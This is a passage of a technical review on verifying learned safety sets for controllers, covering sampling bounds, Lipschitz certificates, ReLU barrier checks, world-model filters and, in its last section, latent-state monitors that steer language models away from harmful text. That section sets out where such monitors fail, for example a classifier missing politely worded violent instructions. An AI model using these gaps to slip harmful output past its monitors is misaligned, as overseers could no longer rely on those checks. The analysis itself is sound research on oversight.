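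For a three-vehicle collision problem with nine state variables, this check removed 26% of the learned safe set. The vehicles collided in five of a million further simulations from the remaining set. The checked set therefore still contains states from which the controller fails, as the bound allows.

A single threshold can also discard many safe states. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training a network for a three-variable car model after 8,000 iterations instead of 100,000. The network's errors were concentrated around one heading, but the single threshold shrank the safe set at every heading. They trained another network to predict where the errors were and used it to sort the states into ten groups. Giving each group its own threshold made the safe set 35% larger.

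### Allowing some failures

One unlucky state can raise the threshold a long way. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow k failures among the n simulations. The claim holds with confidence 1 − β if

Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to k.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k failures when the true failure fraction is ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ.

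On the three-vehicle problem, allowing failures enlarged the checked set from 56% to 81% of the state space, but raised the proven upper limit on failing states from 1 to 26 in 100,000.

The 2023 paper also derives the bound from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past errors to bound future ones. With k failures in n simulations, the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. For 731 failures in 3,684,118 simulations, that share is at least 99.979% with 90% confidence. Lin and Bansal prove that the two approaches give the same bound.

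If the network is poor, every threshold may fail the check. For a rocket with six state variables that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the learned set met the target of ε = 10⁻⁴. After retraining the network on the simulated margins, Lin and Bansal could verify a set covering 19% of the state space.

### What a bound on volume leaves out

Suppose a system has 80 state variables, each between −1 and 1, and its controller fails from every state in which all the variables are between −0.9 and 0.9. This box spans 90% of every axis but holds only 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02%, of the volume, so the claim that at most 0.1% of states fail would be true.

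The failing box contains the centre of the state space, where many systems spend most of their time, but almost every uniformly random state has at least one variable within 0.1 of its limit. In a test with 6,900 simulations, there is a 22% chance that none of them starts in the box. If the box spanned 80% of each axis, finding it with 99.9% confidence would take about 390 million simulations. The number of simulations needed grows exponentially with dimension for a failure region of fixed width, and is independent of dimension only for a region of fixed volume.

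The bound also applies only to states drawn from the same distribution as the test states. We could sample realistic starting states instead of uniform ones. But a safety filter takes over at the edge of the learned set, and a thin layer of failing states there would not violate the bound.

A learned set can also have an accurate volume but an inaccurate boundary. On the 40-variable publisher–subscriber system in *Contract2Reach*, DeepReach with model-predictive labels failed from only 0.25% of the states it accepted, so with enough simulations it would pass a test with ε = 0.3%. But on the ten worst of 100 two-dimensional slices, the distance between its boundary and the true one averaged 0.42, even after leaving out the largest 5% of distances on each slice. The *Contract2Reach* network's failure rate was twelve times as high, at 3.04%, but its boundary error was smaller, at 0.35.

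Simulation is even less conclusive with an adversary, because the program has to choose how the adversary behaves. Givens and colleagues found that when they ran ConDR on Air6D from safe starts, 2.1% of runs ended in collision if the pursuer always turned toward the evader, compared with 7.8% against the trained adversary. Lin and Bansal's guarantee covers systems without a disturbance, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

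### Sampling the residual

Givens and colleagues sample the residual of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation instead of simulating trajectories. Suppose the residual r is at most δ at every state and time, and V̂ never exceeds the margin function l. Subtracting δτ from V̂, where τ is the time remaining, reduces the residual to at most zero, so V̂ − δτ cannot exceed the true value. Therefore, every state with V̂ > δT is safe over the horizon T.

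To estimate δ, they draw 200,000 random pairs of state and time, sort them from smallest to largest violation, and set δ to the violation at rank 198,137, which leaves 1,863 pairs above it. If 1% of all pairs had violations larger than δ, a sample of this size would contain 2,000 of them on average, and 1,863 or fewer only about once in a thousand samples. With confidence 0.999, the violation is therefore at most δ on 99% of the sampling distribution. This calculation uses the earlier formula for k failures, with k = 1,863 and ε = 0.01.

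The table shows δ and the share of the state space that each method labels unsafe after the shift. The true shares are 8.6% for Air3D and 7.4% for Air6D.

| System | δ, DeepReach | δ, ConDR | Unsafe share, DeepReach | Unsafe share, MADR | Unsafe share, ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | 0.018 | 0.004 | 11.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Air6D | 0.056 | 0.033 | 12.9% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Three vehicles, 9 variables | 0.083 | 0.054 | 37.9% | 49.1% | 24.7% |
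| Drone, 13 variables | 0.231 | 0.158 | 12.4% | 17.0% | 7.1% |

ConDR needs the smallest correction in every row, partly because it builds V̂ ≤ l into the network. DeepReach and MADR can violate this condition by up to δ, so with T = 1 their thresholds must be 2δ instead of δ.

Givens and colleagues do not call the result a formal certificate, because the argument requires r ≤ δ everywhere and the sample supports it only on 99% of the distribution. The braking cart shows how much the remaining 1% can matter. Suppose a network has learned the exact value function of a cart whose brakes are 25 times stronger than normal on the last 1% of the rail before the right-hand wall. This cart can stop from full speed within that stretch, so the network labels nearly all the unsafe states in that corner of the square as safe. For the real cart, the residual is positive only when the cart is moving right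 on the last 1% of the rail, which is at most about 0.5% of all pairs. The test would therefore return δ = 0 and leave the false-safe states in place.

Simulations from random states would quickly reveal this network's error, because the corner makes up about 4% of the square. A bad residual in one place can make the values wrong for all the states whose trajectories pass through that place, so a bound on the share of bad residuals does not limit the share of false-safe states.

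### Certifying the neighbourhood of a state

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, certify whole sets of starting states against every disturbance within a given bound. Their systems move in discrete steps and must reach a target without failing on the way. They train the network by reinforcement learning with a discount factor γ, which multiplies the margin at step t by γᵗ. Because γᵗ is positive, the margin keeps its sign, so the exact value function classifies every state correctly for any γ between 0 and 1, unlike the discounted values of Fisac and colleagues.

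One of their two certification methods uses the Lipschitz constant L of the dynamics. Under the same controls, one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, so t steps multiply it by at most Lᵗ. A single simulated trajectory therefore gives a bound on where all nearby trajectories can go under those controls. If the simulated trajectory keeps a large enough margin at every step and ends far enough inside the target, the whole neighbourhood of its starting state is safe. The proof uses the network only to choose the controls, so an error in V̂ may leave a safe neighbourhood uncertified but cannot cause an unsafe one to be certified.

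For the cart with steps of 0.1, L is 1.1 if distance is the largest coordinate difference. From x = 0.3 and v = 0.8, eight steps of full braking bring the cart to rest at x = 0.62. The target is the box |x| ≤ 0.9, |v| ≤ 0.4, which lies inside the viability kernel. The cart stops inside this box, 0.28 from the nearest side. Over eight steps, a difference in starting state grows by a factor of at most 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14, so the proof covers every start within 0.28/2.14 ≈ 0.13 of this one in each coordinate.

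Wind that changes the acceleration by up to 0.2 can increase the distance by as much as 0.02 in each step. By the same estimate, these errors grow to 0.23 over eight steps, and the certified radius falls to 0.024. Calculating the cart's motion exactly gives a radius of 0.12, so the Lipschitz estimate fails to certify most of the neighbourhood. Lunardi and colleagues criticise Lipschitz bounds in general as hard to estimate and often too conservative. Li and colleagues' other method solves the certification problem with second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation.

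Both methods can run in real time around the system's current state, or in advance over a larger set that the user chooses. Li and colleagues tested their framework on a simulated 10-variable highway overtaking problem and a 12-variable race between two real drones. In the drone model, motion along each axis is a double integrator, so the two drones together have the same state variables as six braking carts. One drone has to overtake the other, whose acceleration is uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s², and fly through a gate.

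Certifying a whole state space this way is again subject to the curse of dimensionality. Covering the cube from −1 to 1 takes about 59 neighbourhoods of radius 0.13 in two dimensions and about 4 × 10¹⁰ in twelve. The proof also covers safety only until the system reaches the target. For the drones, the target is a position ahead of the other drone with a higher forward speed, so the proof shows that the drone can overtake safely but not that it can stay safe afterwards.

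### Checking a neural barrier function exactly

To prove safety over an infinite horizon, one can instead check the barrier condition on the boundary of the learned set. This is possible for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. At any state, each neuron is either on or off, and the states with the same on–off pattern form a region with flat sides. Within that region, the network is a linear function h(s) = w · s + b with constant gradient w.

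Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this to check systems without a control input, such as a vehicle with a fixed controller. They prove that the set h ≥ 0 keeps all its trajectories if and only if w · f(s) ≥ 0 at every edge point of every region that contains a full-dimensional piece of the edge. Their program works in three steps:

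1. It uses interval bounds on the neurons to find one region that the edge crosses.
2. It moves from there to the neighbouring regions that contain part of the edge, and repeats this until it has covered a complete connected piece of the edge.
3. In each region, it searches for an edge point where w · f(s) is negative, using an optimisation program or a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic.

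For example, with the cart under the controller u = −v, a small ReLU network can represent h = min(1 − |x|, 1 − |v|, 1 − |x + v|), whose safe set is a hexagon of area 3. On the side x + v = 1, w is (−1, −1) and the velocity is (v, −v), so w · f = 0 and the side passes the test. The other five sides also pass, so every trajectory that starts in the hexagon stays in it forever. If we replace |x + v| with |x + v/2|, the hexagon is larger, but w · f is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and v = 1. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, this one point is enough to prove that some trajectories leave the larger hexagon. According to Ren and colleagues, their method is the first that can refute a ReLU barrier function in this way.

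Their condition avoids the problem that h has no gradient at the kinks. Some earlier methods assumed a value for the derivative there, which Ren and colleagues consider unjustified. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the contingent cone instead, but its method has to examine the combinations of regions that meet at the edge, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of regions.

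When the control is left free, checking each region separately is not enough. In the earlier system x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = x₂ − u, some control satisfies the condition on each side of the square, but the two sides that meet at (1, 1) need opposite controls. Checking each region separately would accept the square, although almost every state in it is unsafe.

### How many regions there are

A network with m neurons has at most 2^m regions. For three layers of 512 ReLU neurons, this limit is about 10⁴⁶². The actual number is much smaller, and only regions on the edge matter, but the count still rises quickly with the number of state variables. A single layer of 50 neurons can divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, a six-dimensional space into 18 million and a ten-dimensional space into 13 billion.

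*SEEV* (2024) identifies listing and checking the edge regions as the step that takes the most computation. Its training therefore penalises networks whose edge has many flat pieces, and its verifier tries sufficient conditions that are easy to compute. This reduces the computation, but *SEEV* still describes higher-dimensional systems as challenging. It also lists exact verification of networks without ReLU's piecewise linear structure as an open problem. DeepReach's networks lack this structure because they use sine functions.

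*Branch and bound* checks the barrier condition on boxes in the state space and does not need linear regions. For each box, the program computes guaranteed bounds on the condition's value over the whole box. If the lower bound is nonnegative, the condition holds throughout the box. If the program finds a point that violates the condition, that point is a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the box and checks the smaller boxes. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this kind of check in the training loop.

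The search may never end if the condition holds with no slack. For the cart's unit disc under u = −x, h = 1 − x² − v² changes at the rate −2xv + 2vx, which is zero. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so on boxes along the disc's edge its lower bound stays slightly negative however small the boxes are.

Suppose instead that the condition holds with a slack of 0.1 and the computed bounds are off by at most the half-width of a box. Boxes of half-width 0.1 are then small enough. Filling the cube from −1 to 1 takes 100 such boxes in two dimensions, a million in six and 10¹² in twelve. Checking only the edge reduces the number of boxes by roughly a factor of ten.

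Lunardi and colleagues mention neural barrier functions that have been tested on systems with up to 16 state variables but have no formal guarantees. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* proves its bounds on a grid instead of checking a network, and handles systems with up to five state variables.

### Comparing the checks

| Check | What a pass establishes | Where the cost grows |
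|---|---|---|
| Simulations from random states | The controller fails from at most a fraction ε of the sampled set within the horizon, with confidence 1 − β | In proportion to 1/ε, whatever the dimension |
| Residuals at random states | The residual is at most δ on a stated share of states and times | In the same way, but without a bound on false-safe states |
| Lipschitz bound around one state | Every state in a neighbourhood reaches the target safely despite disturbances | With the horizon, and exponentially with dimension when covering a whole set |
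| Exact check of a ReLU barrier function | The whole set keeps its trajectories forever, or a counterexample exists | With the number of linear regions on the edge |
| Branch and bound | The barrier condition holds everywhere on the checked set | Exponentially with dimension, and faster when there is little slack |

Lunardi and colleagues suggest proving a weaker property than controlled invariance. They let the state leave the set for a limited number of steps, as long as it respects the constraints and then returns. The cart's box |x| ≤ 0.8, |v| ≤ 0.5 has this property but is not controlled invariant. From the corner x = 0.8, v = 0.5, the control u = −1 takes the cart out to x = 0.925 and, after one unit of time, back into the box at x = 0.8, v = −0.5. Any set with this property lies in the viability kernel, because the state can keep returning to it without breaking the constraints.

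Such sets may be easier to learn and certify because small errors in their shape matter less. Lunardi and colleagues found support for this in measurements on a simulated six-joint robot arm, but they have not tested it thoroughly.

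## Learned dynamics and learned state descriptions

The methods described so far take three things as known: the equation of motion f, the constraint set K and the current state. For a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, nobody can write down any of them, so a program has to learn them from data. Each replacement adds an assumption to the guarantee:

- With learned dynamics, the true system must never deviate from the model by more than a stated bound.
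- With a learned constraint set, every state that the classifier accepts must really lie in K.
- With a learned state description, states that share a description must also share a safe control.

### Model error as an adversary

Suppose a program has learned a model of the dynamics, and the true rate of change differs from the predicted rate by at most e(s) at each state s. The program can treat this error as an adversary, as with the linear envelopes of Sharpless and colleagues, and compute a robust kernel, which lies inside the true kernel.

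The bound usually grows with distance from the data. Suppose that someone has recorded the braking cart only at speeds up to 0.5, where the predicted acceleration is off by at most 0.05. At higher speeds the error may grow by up to 1 per unit of speed, so at top speed it can reach 0.55. For v above 0.5, full braking then slows the cart at a rate of at least 1.45 − v. Stopping from v = 1 takes a distance of up to

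0.5²/(2 × 0.95) + ∫ v/(1.45 − v) dv from 0.5 to 1 ≈ 0.13 + 0.58,

and the last safe position moves from 0.5 to about 0.285. If the error can grow twice as fast, the bound equals the full strength of the brakes at a speed of 0.975, and the robust kernel contains no faster states. A controller that stays in this kernel avoids states about which it has too little data. Without an error bound, the program would use the model's prediction at v = 1 as if it were as reliable as the one at v = 0.5.

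Data alone cannot determine e(s), because the dynamics may change abruptly between two measurements. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) obtains a bound by assuming a Lipschitz constant. The method computes sets that contain every state a robot with unknown dynamics could reach under a given plan. It enlarges each set to cover noise. It then enlarges the set further, in proportion to the Lipschitz constant times the *covering radius* of the data, which is the greatest distance from any state and control to the nearest recorded pair. If the sets avoid every obstacle, the plan is safe.

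The number of measurements needed to keep the covering radius small grows exponentially with the number of state and control variables. With six state variables and two controls, all between −1 and 1, a radius of 0.1 takes at least 10⁸ measurements. A Lipschitz constant estimated from the same data may also be too low, which would make the sets too small.

The error bound can also change while the system runs, for example when a robot walks onto ice. Weekly and Bayen warn that the guarantee from a tube computed in advance is then outdated, and they recompute the tube during operation. Their solver can do this for systems with two to four state variables.

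### Learned constraint sets

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling a bag of Skittles. No formula gives the distance to a spill, so they labelled recorded camera images by hand and trained a classifier to replace the margin function l.

If the classifier's output were within ε of a true margin everywhere, the resulting value function would also be within ε of the true one, because taking minima and maxima never enlarges a difference. A threshold of ε would then give an inner approximation. But training only pushes the outputs above a positive number for safe images and below the negative of that number for failures. The output therefore indicates which side of the boundary a state is on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Nakamura and colleagues let their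 filter intervene at values of 0.3 or 0.4 instead of 0, which adds caution, but these thresholds have no proven meaning as distances.

If a classifier places the cart's wall at 1.05 instead of 1, the last safe position at v = 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.55. For the earlier system x' = 1.01 − x, an error of 0.01 would make every state look safe, although none is.

### A race car with 16,390 inputs

Feng and colleagues treat model error as an adversary during training but do not derive a proof from it. They tested their gradient-free method on simulated F1Tenth cars, small race cars that reach 10 m/s in this test and must not touch the edges of the track. The adversary can push the car sideways and interfere with both controls, acceleration and steering rate. A number between 0 and 0.3 sets the adversary's strength. The network also takes this number as an input, so a user can choose how cautious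 the filter should be.

The main input is a 128-by-128-pixel black-and-white image of the track around the car, seen from above. It covers a larger area when the car is moving faster. The other inputs are speed, steering angle, rate of turn, slip angle, the adversary's strength and time, bringing the total to 16,390 numbers. Training on 20 tracks took about an hour.

In the tests, a filter based on the network adjusted the output of a poorly tuned controller. At each step, the filter sampled possible controls and kept those under which the value did not fall too fast, as in the barrier condition. It then picked the one closest to the controller's output, or used the learned safety controller if none qualified.

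In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, with an adversary strength of 0.1, the filtered car averaged more than 9 m/s and never collided, either on the training tracks or on three new ones. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of trials on the training tracks and 48% on the new ones. After 50 trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

Most of the 16,384 input pixels are redundant. The car's motion has seven variables: two for position, and one each for heading, speed, steering angle, rate of turn and slip angle. On a known track, these determine the whole image. The difficulty of the learning problem therefore depends mainly on the seven variables and the variety of possible tracks, rather than on the number of pixels. The network's advantage is that it works on new tracks, whereas a grid solver would need a new seven-dimensional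 table for each one.

Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 20 smaller tracks and tested the filter on a physical remote-controlled car on an unseen track. With an adversary strength of 0.2 and a delay of about 50 ms, the car completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, it collided three times in the first lap.

In this test, a laptop drew the pictures from the car's position and a map made during a slow first lap, so the test did not involve learning from camera images. A motion-capture system measured the position because the onboard laser scanner became unreliable at higher speeds. The car's top speed was 1.5 m/s, and below that speed the model ignores sideways slip. The speed and steering angle then determine the rate of turn, so the motion has only five independent variables.

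The learned safe set is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. Feng and colleagues set the filter's threshold with Lin and Bansal's statistical check, which cannot rule out failures.

### States that a controller cannot tell apart

When the observations leave out relevant information about the state, the definition of the viability kernel has to change. The usual definition allows a different control at every state, but a controller that cannot distinguish two states must use the same control in both.

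For the cart, the states x = 0.5, v = 1 and x = −0.5, v = −1 both lie on the edge of the kernel. The first needs u = −1 and the second needs u = 1. If a sensor gives the same reading for both, either choice of u leads to failure from one of them, although each state is safe when the controller can tell them apart.

The computation then has to consider sets of possible states. Such a set is viable if a single rule, based only on present and past observations, keeps the system inside K forever from every state in the set. Even the 25-point grid for the cart has about 34 million subsets, so practical methods usually compress the observations into a short list of numbers and treat that list as the state.

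A network that does this is called an *encoder*, and its output is a *latent*. The encoder may discard information that the sensors supplied. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze with a randomly placed block, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. The encoder receives camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block.

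They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They compared three encoders. The first learns only to predict how the scene changes, the second also receives safety labels during training, and the third learns from safety labels alone. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that the filter accepts an unsafe action with a probability of at most 2%.

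| Encoder | Scene pairs told apart | Unsafe actions accepted, block cases | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Prediction and safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Safety labels only | 86% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of the unsafe actions overall. But the first encoder's filter accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, since its latent contained almost no information about the block's position. It kept its overall rate near 2% by refusing many safe actions elsewhere. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of episodes ended in a collision.

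The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave actions chosen by a planner for future work.

Proofs for latent systems need extra margins. According to Mootz and colleagues, Lutkus and colleagues showed in 2025 that a barrier function on the latent keeps the true system safe if it stays far enough from the unsafe set, by a margin proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. A second margin must cover the largest drop in safety between two states with the same latent. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a camera-based system doesn't have.

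### Reachability inside a world model

A *world model* combines an encoder with a network that predicts how the latent changes under each action. Nakamura and colleagues replace the true system with such a model and solve

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over u of the average of V(z⁺) },

where z is the latent, l is the learned failure classifier and z⁺ is the predicted next latent. They train V with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. Training uses only the model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to fail again to learn which states lead to failure.

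Some world models give a range of possible next latents, so the equation averages over them. This average can be positive even when one of the possible outcomes is a failure. For example, if an action leads to a value of 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.04, so the filter counts the action as safe. Nakamura and colleagues note that one could use the worst of several predictions instead.

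The first test used a Dubins car that must avoid a round obstacle. The world model learned from 2,000 recorded drives, each with images and the car's heading, and its latent state has 544 numbers. The true state has three variables, so a grid solver could supply the correct answer. The latent filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. A network trained on the true state and dynamics wrongly labelled 1.1% safe and 0.8% unsafe. From 250 safe starting states, the latent filter's controller avoided the obstacle 240 times and the other network's controller 246 times.

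In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, the classifier registered a failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, while the value function became negative at step 14, when they started to tip. Over 50 starts, the filter reduced the failure rate from 36% to 20%.

For the Skittles task, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. Its latent state consists of 98,304 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues applied the filter to a controller trained on poor demonstrations and counted the runs in which at least one Skittle fell out. The filter reduced these by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4. It also worked with a human operator and did not hinder a well-trained controller.

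This approach can be applied to failures that no equation describes, and it reduced them in practice. But it gives neither an inner nor an outer approximation, because the encoder, dynamics, classifier and value function can all be wrong, and none has an error bound. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only with respect to the training data.

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or not cautious enough. When Nakamura and colleagues left all right turns out of the car's training data, the filter underestimated what the controller could do and labelled states unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn. But if the data contain no examples of a hazard, the model may predict that a dangerous action is harmless.

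Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call such false predictions hallucinations and address them in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. If a filter treats highly uncertain predictions as failures, it keeps the robot away from regions without data, as the robust kernel does for the cart. This protects the robot only if the estimated uncertainty is high wherever the model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) also studies safety analysis when the world model's predictions are wrong.

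The constraint can also change after training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify the failure to avoid with an image of it. The filter treats a latent as a failure if its similarity to the image's latent exceeds a calibrated threshold, which determines the size of the failure set. The guarantee therefore also depends on whether similar latents correspond to similar dangers.

### Hidden states of language models

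A large language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. We can treat writing as a trajectory through these hidden states, with harmful text as the failure set, and ask which states lead to harmful text.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduces BRT-Align, which trains a value function for this purpose. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses barrier functions instead.

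| | Karnik and Bansal | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | Layer-20 hidden state of the last token | Hidden state from an intermediate layer |
| Control | A vector of limited length, added to the state | Any change in the state |
| Failure label | A classifier for offensive language, applied to the text so far | One safe or unsafe label for the whole response |
| Assumed dynamics | Each state determines the next | h' = u |
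| Tests | Five models, three sets of prompts | Four model families, ten kinds of attack |

BRT-Align's value function predicts the lowest margin the text will reach if nobody intervenes. The program intervenes only when this prediction falls to a threshold. It then tries adding random vectors to the hidden state and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.

The trained monitor is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The states with positive values would form an inner approximation if the prediction were exact, because doing nothing is one of the allowed controls. But a single hidden state does not determine the rest of the text, because the next token also depends on stored numbers for all earlier tokens. Karnik and Bansal leave these numbers out because the full state would grow with every token. Two texts with similar hidden states can therefore continue differently, as with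 the indistinguishable states of the cart. Karnik and Bansal also assume that the model always chooses the most likely token, while many applications sample tokens according to their probabilities.

The classifier that supplies the failure label learned to recognise offensive language from about 58 million tweets, so it can miss politely worded instructions for violence. The tests use the same classifier to decide which responses are unsafe, so they measure agreement with the classifier rather than harm.

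A simpler version of BRT-Align trains only on the margin of the finished text. This final margin is never below the lowest margin reached during generation, so the labels can overstate safety and miss text that is harmful only in the middle.

Karnik and Bansal tested models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They trained the monitor on one collection of prompts and also tested it on two others. Both versions detected unsafe responses more accurately than two earlier control-based methods, often several tokens in advance. Steering reduced the number of unsafe responses without making the output less varied or relevant. The language model needs no retraining, and the program can stop a response before the harmful part appears.

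Tran and colleagues train a function b that should be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. Because each response has only one label, all its tokens receive that label, including harmless opening words. If the current hidden state has a negative b, the program changes the state as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition, ∇b · u ≥ −αb, where u is the change from the previous hidden state. When there are several safety requirements, the program combines their functions into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them, so satisfying the combined requirement satisfies them all.

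BarrierSteer's theory assumes h' = u with no limit on u, so the controller can stop the hidden state anywhere, as if the controller of the braking cart could set the velocity directly at every moment. Every state in K is then viable, and the kernel is K itself. This removes the difficulty viability theory was designed to handle, which is that some states in K lead unavoidably out of it. BarrierSteer can correct the present state according to its classifier, but its theory gives no way to identify states from which harmful text will soon be unavoidable.

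Updating the state in discrete steps also breaks the continuous-time guarantee. Suppose a hidden state has one component, b = 1 − h² and α = 4. If h goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the condition requires u ≤ −5/3. Taking u = −5/3 gives a corrected state of 0.5 − 5/3 ≈ −1.17, which is below the safe interval [−1, 1].

Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on the learned functions capturing the intended meaning of safety. The resulting set is neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the states from which a model can avoid harmful text. They argue for the method on practical grounds, because it substantially reduced the success rate of attacks, preserved scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and steered 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method.

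When a language model controls a robot, a program can check the planned motion instead of the model's hidden states. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* takes this approach, so its guarantee depends on the bounds for the robot's dynamics and not on how the language model produced the plan. The state consists of the robot's variables, and a collision is a failure that instruments can measure.
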